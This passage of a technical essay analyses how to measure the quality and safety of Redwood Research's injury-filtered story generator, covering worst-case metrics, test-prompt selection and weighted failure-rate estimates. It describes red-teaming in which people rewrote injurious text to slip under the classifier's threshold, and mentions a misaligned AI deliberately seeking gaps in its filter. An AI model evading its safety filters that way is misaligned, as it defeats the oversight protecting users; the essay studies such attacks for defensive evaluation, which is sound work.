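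The minimum is also difficult to measure when every prompt has a harmless completion. Suppose a filtered model is exactly as good as its generator on all 5,000 prompts, and raters make ten comparisons per prompt and always choose a winner. The filtered model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten comparisons on any one prompt, so we should expect this to happen on about five prompts. The lowest observed win rate would almost certainly be 0%, although the true minimum is 50%. With one comparison per prompt, as in Redwood's tests, a single loss makes the observed minimum 0%.

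### Leaving out the hopeless prompts

The obvious repair is to take the minimum over the other prompts. If H is the set of hopeless prompts, the measure becomes

min q(x), over all x in S but not in H

This works well when one can check whether a task is possible. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) sets the goal of a system that copes with all solvable levels, and a program can check whether a maze has a path to the exit. But no program can check whether a fight scene has a continuation that is both harmless and reasonable. Somebody has to decide that none exists, which is a judgement about every sentence that anyone might write.

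The developer shouldn't use the filter under test to decide which prompts to exclude. If they excluded every prompt with 100 rejections in a row, the potion recipe would be dropped from the test as though it had no harmless completion. With a stricter classifier, more of the filter's failures would be excluded, which could raise its score. People should choose the exclusions, and the list should be the same for every filter.

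People will disagree about borderline prompts, though. When Redwood had two labellers judge each snippet in its test data for injury, they disagreed on 0.39% of the random snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones, many of which were ambiguous. Deciding whether any good harmless completion exists seems harder than their task, which was to judge one specific sentence using a written definition. If even one prompt without such a completion is left in by mistake, the minimum quality can fall back to zero.

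### Measuring the shortfall from what was possible

Instead of excluding hopeless prompts, one can stop penalising the filter for failing where nothing better was possible. The name for this shortfall in decision theory is regret. Beukman and colleagues define it for a level as the score of the best possible policy on that level minus the score of the policy under test. The equivalent for a filter is

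regret(x) = q*(x) − q(x)

where q*(x) is the highest win rate that a never-harmful system could reach on prompt x. The worst-case measure is then the largest regret in S, and lower is better. On a hopeless prompt, q*(x) is low as well, so a poor completion causes little or no regret. On the potion recipe, q*(x) is at least 50% and a filter that always returns nothing has a win rate of zero, so the regret is at least 50 points.

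The main weakness is that nobody knows q*(x). One also has to decide which systems it should cover. If it covers every possible system, it includes one that writes like a skilled novelist, which would beat Redwood's small generator on almost every prompt. The filter would then have large regret even on peaceful prompts where it rejected nothing.

A narrower baseline for the filter is the same generator with a perfect classifier. Regret then measures the damage from classifier errors but not from generator failures. If the generator never writes the hero's escape, the perfect classifier can't accept it either, so missing it adds nothing to the real filter's regret.

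It would also be possible to let human writers supply the best harmless sentence but limit the target to parity with the generator:

regret(x) = min( q*(x), 50% ) − q(x)

This version would count both generator and classifier failures without penalising the filter for the generator's usual mediocre output. It would require a writer to attempt every difficult prompt, and raters to make more comparisons to judge those attempts. For filters that sometimes improve on the generator, one would set negative values to zero.

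Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) made a similar correction in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They wanted to train a language model to predict text well on any topic, including topics that were rare in its training data. When they compared topics by absolute prediction error, training concentrated almost entirely on topics that are hard to predict, such as long news stories, even where the model had little room to improve. They therefore subtracted an estimate of the lowest possible error on each topic, which they got from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The result would be the same if all the estimates were too high or too low by the same amount.

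Regret has another weakness, which Beukman and colleagues call "regret stagnation". In their example, some levels are T-shaped mazes in which the system can't see which arm holds the goal. Its regret there is 1.0 and can't fall. On ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve, its regret is never more than 0.9. A system that never learns the ordinary mazes therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that solves them all.

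The same could happen with a filter. Suppose one prompt is so ambiguous that no available classifier can separate its harmless completions from its harmful ones, so every filter has a regret of 40 points on it. Then a filter with a regret of 39 points on every other prompt ties with one that has zero regret on the others. Beukman and colleagues deal with this by fixing the system's behaviour on the worst levels, minimising regret on the rest, and repeating. When comparing filters, it might be enough to break ties by regret on the next-worst prompt.

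### Ignoring or averaging the tail

A developer may be unable to say which prompts are hopeless but fairly confident that they are rare. They could then allow a fixed share of failures by using a low quantile of q(x). The α-quantile is the lowest value v for which at least a share α of prompts have win rates of v or less:

v_α = min { v : P( q(x) ≤ v ) ≥ α }

In finance, this is called value at risk. With α set at 1%, the measure can stay above zero as long as prompts with no harmless completion make up less than 1% of the distribution, but it is unaffected by how bad the results on those prompts are. It can also change abruptly when the filter has barely changed. If the share of these prompts rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the 1% quantile might fall from 40% to zero.

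Averaging over the tail avoids the sudden drop. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean win rate over the worst share α of prompts. When there are no ties at the boundary, it is

CVaR_α = E[ q(x) | q(x) ≤ v_α ]

CVaR equals average quality when α is 100% and approaches the minimum as α approaches zero. Suppose a test has ten prompts and the two lowest win rates are 0% and 20%. With α at 20%, CVaR is the average of those two, 10%. If the lowest win rate rises to 10%, CVaR rises to 15%, but the 20% quantile doesn't change.

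Hopeless prompts still limit the score. If they make up 1% of the distribution and α is 5%, they account for a fifth of the tail. If they make up 5% or more and their win rates are zero, CVaR is zero for every never-harmful filter and, like the minimum, can't be used to compare them. So α has to be well above the share of hopeless prompts, and choosing it requires an estimate of that share.

The tail can also consist largely of prompts that nobody cares about. In the language-modelling study, Oren and colleagues found CVaR over individual sentences too conservative, because the hardest sentences include ungrammatical ones, and a model can improve on those by getting worse at valid text. Fan fiction has similar prompts, such as one that is mostly a row of dashes.

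Measuring CVaR by prompt requires repeated comparisons on each prompt, for the same reason that measuring the minimum does. With only one comparison per prompt, the worst 5% of observed results will all be losses, so the estimate will be zero even for a filter that is as good as its generator on every prompt.

Some recent work on language models uses CVaR in a way that looks similar but measures something else. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from an earlier method that trains a model to improve its worst responses. For each prompt, it takes the mean score of the worst share α of the model's possible responses, and it then averages these means over all prompts:

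E[ CVaR_α( score of a response to x ) ], with x drawn from X

This measure penalises a model that usually answers a prompt well but occasionally answers it terribly. It doesn't give extra weight to a prompt on which every answer is poor. Such a prompt is just one term in the average, so a model can score well and still fail completely on a few prompts.

They argue that no single value of α is likely to suit all applications, and that creative writing can tolerate a larger α than medical or legal advice. They therefore train one model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose its value after training. In their experiments, this model performed about as well as models trained separately for particular values.

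*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) comes closer to what a filter's developer needs because it develops a way to control CVaR with a guarantee. It suggests language-model alignment as a possible application. But the guarantee requires the loss to be monotone, which here would mean that it only rises or only falls as the threshold falls. A filter's loss of quality may not meet this requirement, since a stricter threshold can also remove incoherent sentences and improve the output. The cases used for calibration must also be exchangeable with later ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. The guarantee therefore wouldn't apply to crime novels if the filter had been calibrated on fan fiction.

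CVaR is also the lowest average quality that any reweighting of the prompts can produce if no prompt counts more than 1/α times its original weight. With α at 5%, the reweighting could make fight scenes up to twenty times as common. Distributionally robust optimization generalises this idea by training a model to do as well as possible on the worst of a set of possible distributions.

Researchers have applied that approach to language models with other kinds of sets. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use it to give more weight to difficult parts of a response during training, and report a gain of 4.4 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, uses it to choose instructions for a model by their worst expected result over distributions close to the one used for testing.

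### The worst group of prompts

A developer who knows what kinds of prompts matter can name them in advance and report the lowest group average:

Q_group = min E[ q(x) | x in group k ], over all groups k

For a story filter, the groups might be fights, illness, accidents, romance and description. Unlike the other measures of the tail, this one doesn't require a reliable estimate of q(x) for each prompt. One comparison per prompt is enough if each group has enough prompts.

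Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the corresponding measure for image and text classifiers, calling it group distributionally robust optimization. They chose groups because guarding against every nearby distribution can focus training on implausible cases and make a model too pessimistic. In one task, the model classified birds in photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst group was only 60.0%.

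Training for the worst group wasn't enough alone, because large models could fit every group's training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues also had to add a strong penalty to discourage such close fitting. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 84.6%, while average accuracy was 96.6%. Similarly, a filter's final score should come from prompts that weren't used to set its threshold, because one could easily choose a threshold that happens to suit the few examples in a small group.

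Scores for small groups are also imprecise. A random sample of 5,000 fan-fiction prompts would contain at most about 50 that are at all likely to lead to an injury. With one comparison per prompt, the group's average could have a margin of error of around 14 points. A developer would have to collect more of these prompts to reduce it.

Averaging within groups makes the measure less sensitive to a single hopeless prompt. If 10% of fight scenes are hopeless and the rest are at parity, the group's average is 45%, so the measure can still distinguish a good filter from a bad one. But someone has to choose the groups, and a poorly chosen group can hide failures. If all adventure stories form one group, a filter could fail on every poisoning scene and lose only a few points.

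A group in which most prompts are hopeless causes the opposite problem. Prompts about executions, for example, might have the lowest average quality whatever the filter did in other groups. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem in training, where a group with many wrong labels can keep a higher loss than the others or lead the model to memorise them.

If the system's own results define the groups, no one has to draw the boundaries. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often a model gets at least one right answer in eight attempts. The method updates the groups during training and gives more weight to those with high losses. In their experiments, most of the extra weight moved to problems at the edge of what the model could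 solve, and its success rate over eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% relative to standard training.

That makes sense for training, where difficulty should change as the model learns, but it would be a poor way to evaluate filters. Two filters would be scored on different groups of prompts, and grouping by acceptance rate would put the potion recipe with the most desperate fight scenes.

Oren and colleagues combined groups with a correction for difficulty, which seems the most promising approach for story filters too. They grouped text by topic, measured each topic's error relative to the estimated best, and trained for the worst mixture of topics. In one experiment, the training text was 10% restaurant reviews and 90% news. Their method lowered the model's perplexity on reviews (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. The equivalent measure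 for a filter would be its largest average regret in any group. Writers would attempt harmless sentences for a sample of prompts from each group, and their results would set that group's standard. Executions would then count against a filter only to the extent that a writer could have done better.

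## Which prompts a filtered model should be tested on

Average quality, CVaR and the worst group's average are all computed on a set of prompts, and changing the set can change the score as much as changing the measure. Suppose a filter has a win rate of 50% on peaceful scenes and 20% on fights. Its average quality is 49.7% if fights make up 1% of the test, and 35% if they make up half.

### Random excerpts

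Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood tested quality on random fan-fiction excerpts. They used rules of thumb to remove most of the material before and after each story. They then sampled four-sentence passages of up to 1,200 characters, dropped any that weren't in English or had very few letters, and had the generator replace the fourth sentence. Their software counted sentences by full stops, so several sentences ending in exclamation marks could count as one.

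Random sampling can also mean giving an equal chance to each story or to each passage. If a researcher picks a story first and then a passage from it, a one-page story has as much weight as a novel. If the researcher picks passages from the whole archive, the novel has hundreds of times more weight. The second method is closer to what someone reading through the archive would see, but neither accounts for which stories people actually read.

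In 2021, Shlegeris had doubts about testing on random excerpts because almost none of them are fight scenes. He thought the test would mostly show whether the filtered model matched the generator on prompts where that should be extremely easy.

Redwood's finished classifiers rejected about 30% of completions for random prompts, more than ten times the share that contained an injury, so most of those rejections were false alarms. A random sample of prompts is a good way to measure how these false alarms affect quality for an ordinary reader, but it contains too few fights to measure quality in fight scenes.

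### How rare injuries are

Shlegeris estimated that under 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. This seems to conflict with Redwood's 2022 safety test, in which labellers found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 random snippets (2.4%).

These figures count different things. Let v(x) be the probability that a single unfiltered completion of prompt x is injurious. The 2021 estimate is the share of prompts for which v(x) is above some level t, which Shlegeris didn't specify:

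P( v(x) > t )

The 2022 figure estimates the average of v(x) over all prompts:

E[ v(x) ]

A picnic scene with a 1% chance of an accident adds nothing to the first quantity but does add to the second.

The figures suggest that most injuries come from prompts that nobody would have picked out as dangerous. Even if every prompt in Shlegeris's 1% always led to an injury, those prompts would account for only 1 of the 2.4 percentage points, leaving 1.4 from other prompts. This is plausible because Redwood's broad definition of injury includes illness and deaths that a character merely mentions.

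The split is approximate. The 2021 figure was a passing estimate, made while Redwood was still sampling snippets less uniformly. The 2022 labellers had no "Unsure" option, because of a miscommunication with the company that supplied them, so they had to mark each borderline snippet as injurious or not.

### Scenes likely to turn violent

A developer who cares about fights could test only on prompts that are likely to lead to an injury. This would measure quality on the prompts where the filter rejects the most outputs.

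One way to find prompts that often lead to injuries is to have the generator continue each candidate twenty times, ask people to label the continuations, and keep the prompts for which five or more contain an injury. The selection then depends on the generator, since one trained mostly on spy stories may have someone shot in a scene that another would continue with a conversation. The developer should therefore choose the prompts once and keep them when the generator changes, so that the scores before and after the change come from the same test.

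A low score on these prompts would be hard to interpret, because some may have no good harmless continuation and others may have several. The collection would also miss most of the injuries that arise in peaceful scenes.

### Scenes in which the author wrote an injury

Shlegeris suggested another option, testing the model on excerpts "that were completed injuriously in the original fanfic". The original story already contains each excerpt's next sentence, so this selection doesn't depend on any generator or classifier.

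The result might not look much like a collection of fights. Let a(x) be the probability that an author continues prompt x with an injury. Selecting on the author's sentence multiplies the prompt's original weight by

a(x) / E[ a(x) ]

Suppose 1% of excerpts are fights, in which authors injure a character 60% of the time, and that they do so in 1.8% of all other excerpts. The overall rate is then 2.4%, the same as the generator's. Fights make up 25% of the selected prompts, 25 times their usual share, but the other 75% are still scenes where an injury was unlikely.

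An author's decision to hurt a character also doesn't mean that the story required it. Redwood's training data offers some evidence. The classifier needed more examples of injuries, so Ziegler and colleagues searched for excerpts whose original fourth sentence seemed to describe one. One of their search rules required the word "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword", and excluded food words such as "bread". The generator then wrote a new fourth sentence, and people labelled it.

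Labellers found injuries in only 10% of the resulting training snippets and 5% of the validation snippets. So a small language model usually wrote a next sentence without an injury, even where the author's own next sentence apparently contained one. The search rules must have matched some harmless sentences too, and many of the generator's harmless sentences may have been poor. Still, an injury in the author's next sentence looks like weak evidence that a prompt is hopeless.

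### Scenes that could have gone either way

The reader who had expected the project to aim for worst-case quality proposed a narrower collection, limited to excerpts that the author continued with an injury but could plausibly have continued without one. They called this "the interesting case" and suggested labeling such excerpts by hand.

Redwood's 2022 quality test didn't use a collection of prompts known to have reasonable, harmless continuations, but building one would be fairly simple. A writer sees the prompt without the original author's continuation and tries to continue it harmlessly. Someone else judges whether the writer's continuation is both harmless and reasonable, and adds the prompt to the collection if so. The instructions could ask for three or four sentences instead of one, to stop writers from just delaying the harm.

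Finding prompts that have a good continuation is easier than deciding which prompts have none, because a writer only has to write one good sentence to include a prompt. If the writer fails on a prompt that does have a good continuation, the collection just loses that prompt.

Finding candidates would take the most work. If someone is injured in 2.4% of excerpts, about 42,000 random excerpts must be checked to find 1,000 injuries, and the writers will then fail on some of those. Redwood labelled more than twice that many snippets for its safety test, so this amount of checking is feasible. Keyword searches would reduce the checking, but they would be more likely to miss poisonings than sword wounds.

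This looks like the best of the fan-fiction collections for measuring quality in difficult scenes. When a filter fails on one of these prompts, its generator or classifier is at fault, because a person has already shown that a good harmless sentence exists. But the score doesn't measure how often readers encounter such scenes, so it should accompany the average over random excerpts. It also doesn't measure how well the system's fallback handles hopeless prompts.

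### Prompts written to cause failures

Redwood also tested its classifiers on examples that people had written to fool them. Contractors edited an injurious snippet until the classifier's score fell below the threshold, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. In one session that Ziegler and colleagues published, a contractor started with a line about searching through "over a hundred bodies" and lowered the score from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The edited version described mummified bodies in a "fog maze".

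The contractors could edit the completion as well as the prompt, and could use sentences the generator would almost never write, so the test measured only the classifier, not the whole filtered model. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience, but mainly because they expected that a powerful misaligned system might deliberately look for gaps in its filter.

The failure rate on examples collected by attacking a classifier isn't one that any user would experience. The attack tool accepted only snippets that scored below the threshold, so by definition the classifier missed every injury in the set collected against it. On random snippets, the classifier trained only on story data missed 2 of 2,447.

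The effort needed to find a failure is more informative. Contractors took about twice as long to find each failure in the classifier with the most adversarial training as in the one with none. But in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler described a much worse failure that a colleague had found in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious to a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of Redwood's own attack. If so, it may not be much safer against other attacks.

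Adversarial prompts are less useful for measuring quality, because an adversary can simply write hopeless ones.

### Counting the injuries that get through

A filter's failure rate, F, is the probability that it returns an injurious completion for a prompt drawn from X:

F = E[ c(x, π̃(x)) ], with x drawn from X

Here c is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise. Like average quality, F depends on X. Suppose a filter fails on 0.1% of fights and 0.002% of other scenes. Its failure rate is about 0.003% if fights make up 1% of prompts, but about seventeen times that, 0.051%, if they make up half.

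Ziegler and colleagues used the 100,033 labelled snippets to estimate F for random excerpts. They didn't just count injuries among the accepted snippets, because that would have given too little weight to prompts with low acceptance rates.

For example, suppose half of all prompts are easy. The classifier accepts 90% of their completions, and none of those are injurious. On the other half it accepts 10%, and 1% of those are injurious. A user gets one accepted completion per prompt, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. In a test with 10,000 completions from each half, the classifier accepts 9,000 from easy prompts and 1,000 from hard ones, and ten of the latter are injurious. Dividing these ten failures by the 10,000 accepted completions gives 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate.

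To correct this, the researchers generated 100 new completions for each prompt and used the accepted share, p̂(x), as an estimate of p(x). They then gave each snippet a weight of w(x) = 1/p̂(x):

F̂ = Σ w(x)·c(x, y) / Σ w(x)

In the example, each accepted hard snippet has a weight of 10 and each accepted easy one about 1.11. The ten failures have a total weight of 100, and all the accepted snippets together have a weight of 20,000. Dividing the first total by the second gives the correct failure rate of 0.5%.

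As printed in the 2022 paper, the sums run over the whole test set, but the estimate makes sense only if they are limited to the accepted snippets. Otherwise, the thousands of injuries that the classifier caught would count as failures.

The table compares the published estimates with the unweighted rates, which one can work out from the false positive rates.

| Classifier's training data | Injuries accepted | Unweighted rate | Weighted estimate | Published 95% interval |
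|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story data only | 2 | 0.0028% | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| Plus hand-written examples | 3 | 0.0042% | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0028% | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| Plus tool-assisted examples | 2 | 0.0027% | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The correction was small. The weights should add up to about 100,000, so an estimate of 0.0030% means that the two failures had a combined weight of about 3. The classifier must have accepted roughly two-thirds of the completions on those prompts, so they were not desperate fight scenes.

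Across all the classifiers, there are only four different snippets, and most are bits of conversation. In one, a character tells Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which might mean he was injured or ill, or that he was drunk. The researchers considered only one of the four clearly injurious, a line implying that a character called Alex has died. The classifier with tool-assisted training caught that line, so neither of its two failures was clearly injurious.

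Two or three failures are too few to show which classifier is safest, since the best and worst differ by a single snippet. Each classifier's failure rate is also very uncertain. If the true rate were three times the rate implied by two failures, a test of this size would find six failures on average, but it would still find two or fewer about 6% of the time.

Rare prompts with large weights are a bigger problem. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand the classifier accepts only 1% of completions, and all of those are injurious. This is a pessimistic, extreme version of Shlegeris's worry about accepting the hundredth completion after ninety-nine rejections. The test set would contain about 100 such prompts, with a 37% chance that the classifier accepted none of their snippets. The system makes up to 100 attempts, so it would return an injurious completion on 63% of these prompts. That alone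 would make the failure rate about 0.06%, twenty times the published estimate. Ziegler and colleagues warned that they had probably missed a few failures with large weights, so their intervals were too narrow.

Labelling mistakes matter at this scale too. The classifiers accepted more than 70,000 snippets that labellers had marked as harmless. If the labellers missed an injury in one of every 10,000, there were about seven more failures.

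The test is good evidence that filtering greatly reduced the injury rate on random excerpts from the original 2.4%. It can't confirm a rate as precise as 0.003%, and it doesn't show how safe the filter is on a collection of fight scenes.

### Testing on extra fights and correcting for them

A developer can include extra fights in a test and still estimate the average for ordinary readers. The method, called importance weighting, gives each prompt a weight that reverses the change in how often it appears:

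u(x) = (probability of x in the target distribution) / (probability of x in the test)

The 1/p(x) correction works the same way, except that there the classifier's rejections had distorted the sample.

Take the filter with win rates of 50% on peaceful scenes and 20% on fights, and suppose that fights make up 1% of the target distribution. The developer tests it on 1,000 fights and 1,000 peaceful scenes. Each fight has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each peaceful scene has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the filtered model wins 200 comparisons on fights and 500 on peaceful scenes, the estimate is

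(200 × 0.02 + 500 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 49.7%

Without the weights, the result would be 35%.

The extra fights make the estimate for fights much more precise. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would include only about 20 fights, so the margin of error on their win rate would be about 18 points. With 1,000 fights it is about 2.5. But only 1,000 prompts now represent the peaceful scenes that make up 99% of the target, so the margin on the overall average rises from 2.2 points to 3.1. (These figures assume that raters choose a winner every time.) A standard formula gives the number of random prompts that would be about as informative for the average:

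n_eff = (Σ u)² / Σ u²

Here it comes to about 1,020, so the developer loses almost half the value of the 2,000 prompts for estimating the average.

The same design improves a safety measurement only if the developer guesses correctly where the failures are, and a wrong guess can make the measurement worse. If a filter let through an injury on 1% of fight prompts and on no others, a random sample of 2,000 prompts would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any failure. The enriched test would find about ten, and the weights would convert that count to the correct overall rate of 0.01%. But Redwood's few known failures came from prompts on which the classifier accepted most completions. Adding fights would probably have found fewer failures of that kind, and each one found would have been weighted nearly double.

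Shlegeris thought that labeling completions that score just below the threshold was a reliable guess. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a completion scored 0.9% is nine times as likely to be injurious as one scored 0.1%. However, he described his classifier's scores as "extremely uncalibrated".

He also argued that there is "no free lunch" beyond this. If some method can pick out completions that the classifier has probably misjudged, the deployed system can also use it to treat those completions more cautiously. For instance, if a second classifier spots injuries that the first one misses, the system can run both. The remaining mistakes are then the ones the method doesn't find.

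Ziegler and colleagues thought plain random sampling was probably the only unbiased way to estimate the failure rate. Importance weighting is also unbiased if the developer knows the weights and every prompt has some chance of selection. But an estimate can still be far too low if the sample misses one failure with a large weight.

Both conditions are easy to break. If a developer keeps only excerpts that mention a weapon, reweighting the results can't show how the filter handles poisonings, because the test contains none. The weights can also be wrong. Shlegeris described having to estimate quality from prompts the team had sampled using "a particular incorrect attempt at importance sampling". Such data can still be used if someone can reconstruct the probabilities the team actually used.

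### RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers studying toxic text faced the same problem a year before Redwood began. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested how often language models continue web text with something toxic. The researchers estimated that only 2.1% of documents in one large collection of web pages and 4.3% in another were toxic, so they deliberately included more toxic text.

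RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from sentences scored by Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. It uses 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1, and splits each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the second half shows how a person continued it.

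Gehman and colleagues reported results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, which avoids most of the distortion from oversampling. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued each prompt 25 times, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. Pooling all the prompts would give about 57%. If 2.1% of the prompts were toxic, the same share as among documents in the first collection, the pooled figure would be about 49%.

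The separate results also show that a safety method can work better on one kind of prompt than another. Further training on non-toxic text cut GPT-2's figure from 48% to 23% for non-toxic prompts, but only from 88% to 59% for toxic prompts.

But the non-toxic prompts weren't typical either. The researchers had chosen sentences by their overall toxicity, and half of the sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore have been the first halves of toxic sentences. These prompts look harmless by themselves but may lead naturally to toxic text. The data support Gehman and colleagues' conclusion that models can produce toxic text even in innocuous contexts, but the 48% isn't a good estimate for innocuous web text in general.

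*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later language model, notes that human continuations of low-toxicity prompts in this collection are fairly toxic because of how the researchers sampled the sentences. A developer who compared a model's output with those continuations might therefore conclude that the model was less toxic than people usually are.

The choice of scoring tool also matters. On the Allen Institute for AI's project page, *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the researchers caution that automated tools miss subtle offensiveness and wrongly flag harmless text about sensitive topics or by minority groups. Some sentences in the top bands are therefore probably harmless. Keyword searches for injuries would have similar problems, so people should check at least a sample of the prompts in each band.

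### Prompts from real users

For a system already in use, the natural test is a random sample of its users' prompts. This measures the quality and safety that users experience. No such sample is available before launch, and early users may not resemble later ones.

Redwood's demonstration attracted unusual prompts. Shlegeris put a version of the filter online in 2021 and invited readers to find its worst failures. One reader tried lines adapted from Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*, a poem about a hanging, hoping that the classifier would miss poetic descriptions of death. The generator turned them into a story about a man being buried alive. A completion in which someone slams the coffin lid scored 16%, but one in which the lid is fixed in place scored 2.7%, well below the demonstration's 10% threshold. Tuning a filter on prompts like these would prepare it for attacks, but the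 prompts wouldn't show how well it served people writing ordinary stories.

The filter can also change which prompts it receives. Suppose fights make up 2% of the scenes that users want to write, and the filter fails on all of them. If every affected user tries twice more, fights rise to nearly 6% of requests. If those users leave instead, fights almost disappear from the logs. Measured average quality falls in the first case and rises in the second, although the filter hasn't changed. Developers can correct for retries by counting each scene once. To correct for departures, they need some record of what people wanted before they left, such as a sample of prompts from before the filter was introduced.

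In longer stories, the model's outputs change which prompts it receives, because each accepted sentence becomes part of the next prompt. If the filter keeps postponing a sword's impact, it will keep receiving prompts in which a sword is about to land. Even a few stories with fights could then produce a growing share of difficult prompts.

Some shifts in what users request don't require a new test. If fights rise from 1% to 5% of requests but the win rates stay at 20% on fights and 50% elsewhere, the developer can reweight the old results and get an average of 48.5%. But the developer has to collect new comparisons if the fights themselves have changed, or if users have started asking for something the old test didn't include, such as recipes.

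## How the measure of quality changes how strict the filter can be

A developer can use a measure of quality and a set of test prompts to set the filter's threshold. They decide how much quality they are willing to lose, then lower the threshold, making the filter stricter, until the measured loss reaches that limit. The choice of measure therefore affects safety as well as quality. If the measure hardly changes when the filter ruins fight scenes, the developer can make the filter much stricter before reaching the limit.

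### Keeping average quality above 48%

For their final classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues estimated average quality from their stored comparisons and used the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval was still above 48%. The thresholds ranged from 0.174% to 0.208%, so each classifier accepted a completion only if it scored about 0.2% or less.

These thresholds don't show which classifier was strictest, because the same score can mean different things in different classifiers. The classifier with the highest threshold, 0.208%, wrongly rejected 27.0% of harmless completions, while one with a threshold of 0.18% wrongly rejected 24.5%, even though raising the threshold makes any single classifier more lenient. The researchers kept the loss of quality roughly the same across classifiers, instead of the score, so they could compare how many injuries each one missed.

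Because the rule uses the lower end of the interval, the result also depends on how many comparisons the developer collects. With a margin of error of 1 point, the estimated average has to be above 49%. With four times as many comparisons, the margin falls to about half a point, and an estimate just above 48.5% is enough. More data can therefore justify a stricter filter even if the estimate hasn't improved.

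The rule also relies on the raters' judgement. Ziegler, posting on a discussion forum as dmz, reported that the team had checked 100 random comparisons from an earlier round of quality data. The team disagreed with the raters on five, four of them over whether the pair was a tie. He said they had no figures on how often raters agreed with one another.

Redwood used a much looser threshold when collecting adversarial examples for training. Contractors could submit any injurious snippet that scored below 5%, which is at least 24 times the final thresholds. This produced more examples, but Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that these might be less representative of the failures that would get past the final filters.

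### An earlier rule based on KL divergence

Earlier in the project, Redwood had set thresholds by limiting how much the filter changed the generator's output, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Redwood chose thresholds that gave a divergence of 0.5 because they had found no significant loss of quality at that level in an early test. Once that limit is set, a developer can apply the rule to a new classifier without raters.

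For a single prompt, the divergence of the filtered model from the generator is

KL( P̃ ‖ P ) = Σ P̃(y | x) · ln[ P̃(y | x) / P(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all completions y. A rejected completion has a probability of zero in the filtered model, so it adds nothing. Filtering divides the probability of every accepted completion by p(x), so the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/p(x). The filtered probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

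KL( P̃ ‖ P ) = ln( 1/p(x) ) = −ln p(x)

The divergence is 0.11 when the classifier accepts 90% of completions, 0.69 when it accepts half, and 4.6 when it accepts 1%. It is also the logarithm of the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs.

Assuming that at least one acceptable output exists, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* and show that no other method that always satisfies the filter has a smaller divergence. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) adds that only conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the acceptable outputs. In this sense, rejection sampling changes the generator's output distribution as little as possible while always satisfying the classifier.

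A small change can still make the output much worse, because the formula doesn't depend on which completions the classifier rejects. If the classifier rejects half of them, the divergence is 0.69 whether it removes the author's notes or the best sentences.

Averaging over prompts hides something else. Here are two filters with the same mean divergence of 0.5:

- An even filter accepts 61% of completions on every prompt, since −ln 0.61 is about 0.5.
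- An uneven filter accepts everything on 90% of prompts and only 0.7% of completions on the other 10%. The divergence on those prompts is about 5, and a tenth of 5 is 0.5.

The even filter lets a sentence through quickly for every prompt. But for a tenth of prompts, the uneven filter would let nothing through about half the time, even after 100 attempts.

The two filters also differ in how much they could damage quality, because the loss on a prompt is at most half its rejection rate. If raters never preferred a replacement, the even filter could reduce average quality to about 30%. The uneven filter could reduce it only to about 45%, but it could bring the win rate close to zero on a tenth of prompts. So a limit on the mean divergence doesn't guarantee good quality, either on average or in the worst case. Redwood had to rely on its early test with raters to know that 0.5 was acceptable.

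If nothing passes the filter on even one prompt, p(x) is zero there and the mean divergence is infinite. The rule would then forbid that threshold. In practice, a developer can only estimate p(x) from a limited number of samples, and might treat any estimate below 1% as 1%. Those prompts would then each have a divergence of 4.6. If they made up 1% of the test, they would add only 0.046 to the mean, less than a tenth of the limit. How the developer handles very low estimates therefore determines whether the rule behaves more like a worst-case measure or an average.

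The 2022 preprint is inconsistent about which rule produced the final thresholds. Its main text attributes them to the 48% rule, but an appendix attributes the same numbers, after rounding, to the divergence limit of 0.5. Both rules may have given nearly the same thresholds. A filter that rejects 30% of random completions must have a mean divergence of at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If it also needs at most 2.5 draws per prompt on average, the mean divergence can't exceed ln 2.5, or 0.92. Redwood's filters had roughly these rejection rates, and 0.5 is between the two bounds.

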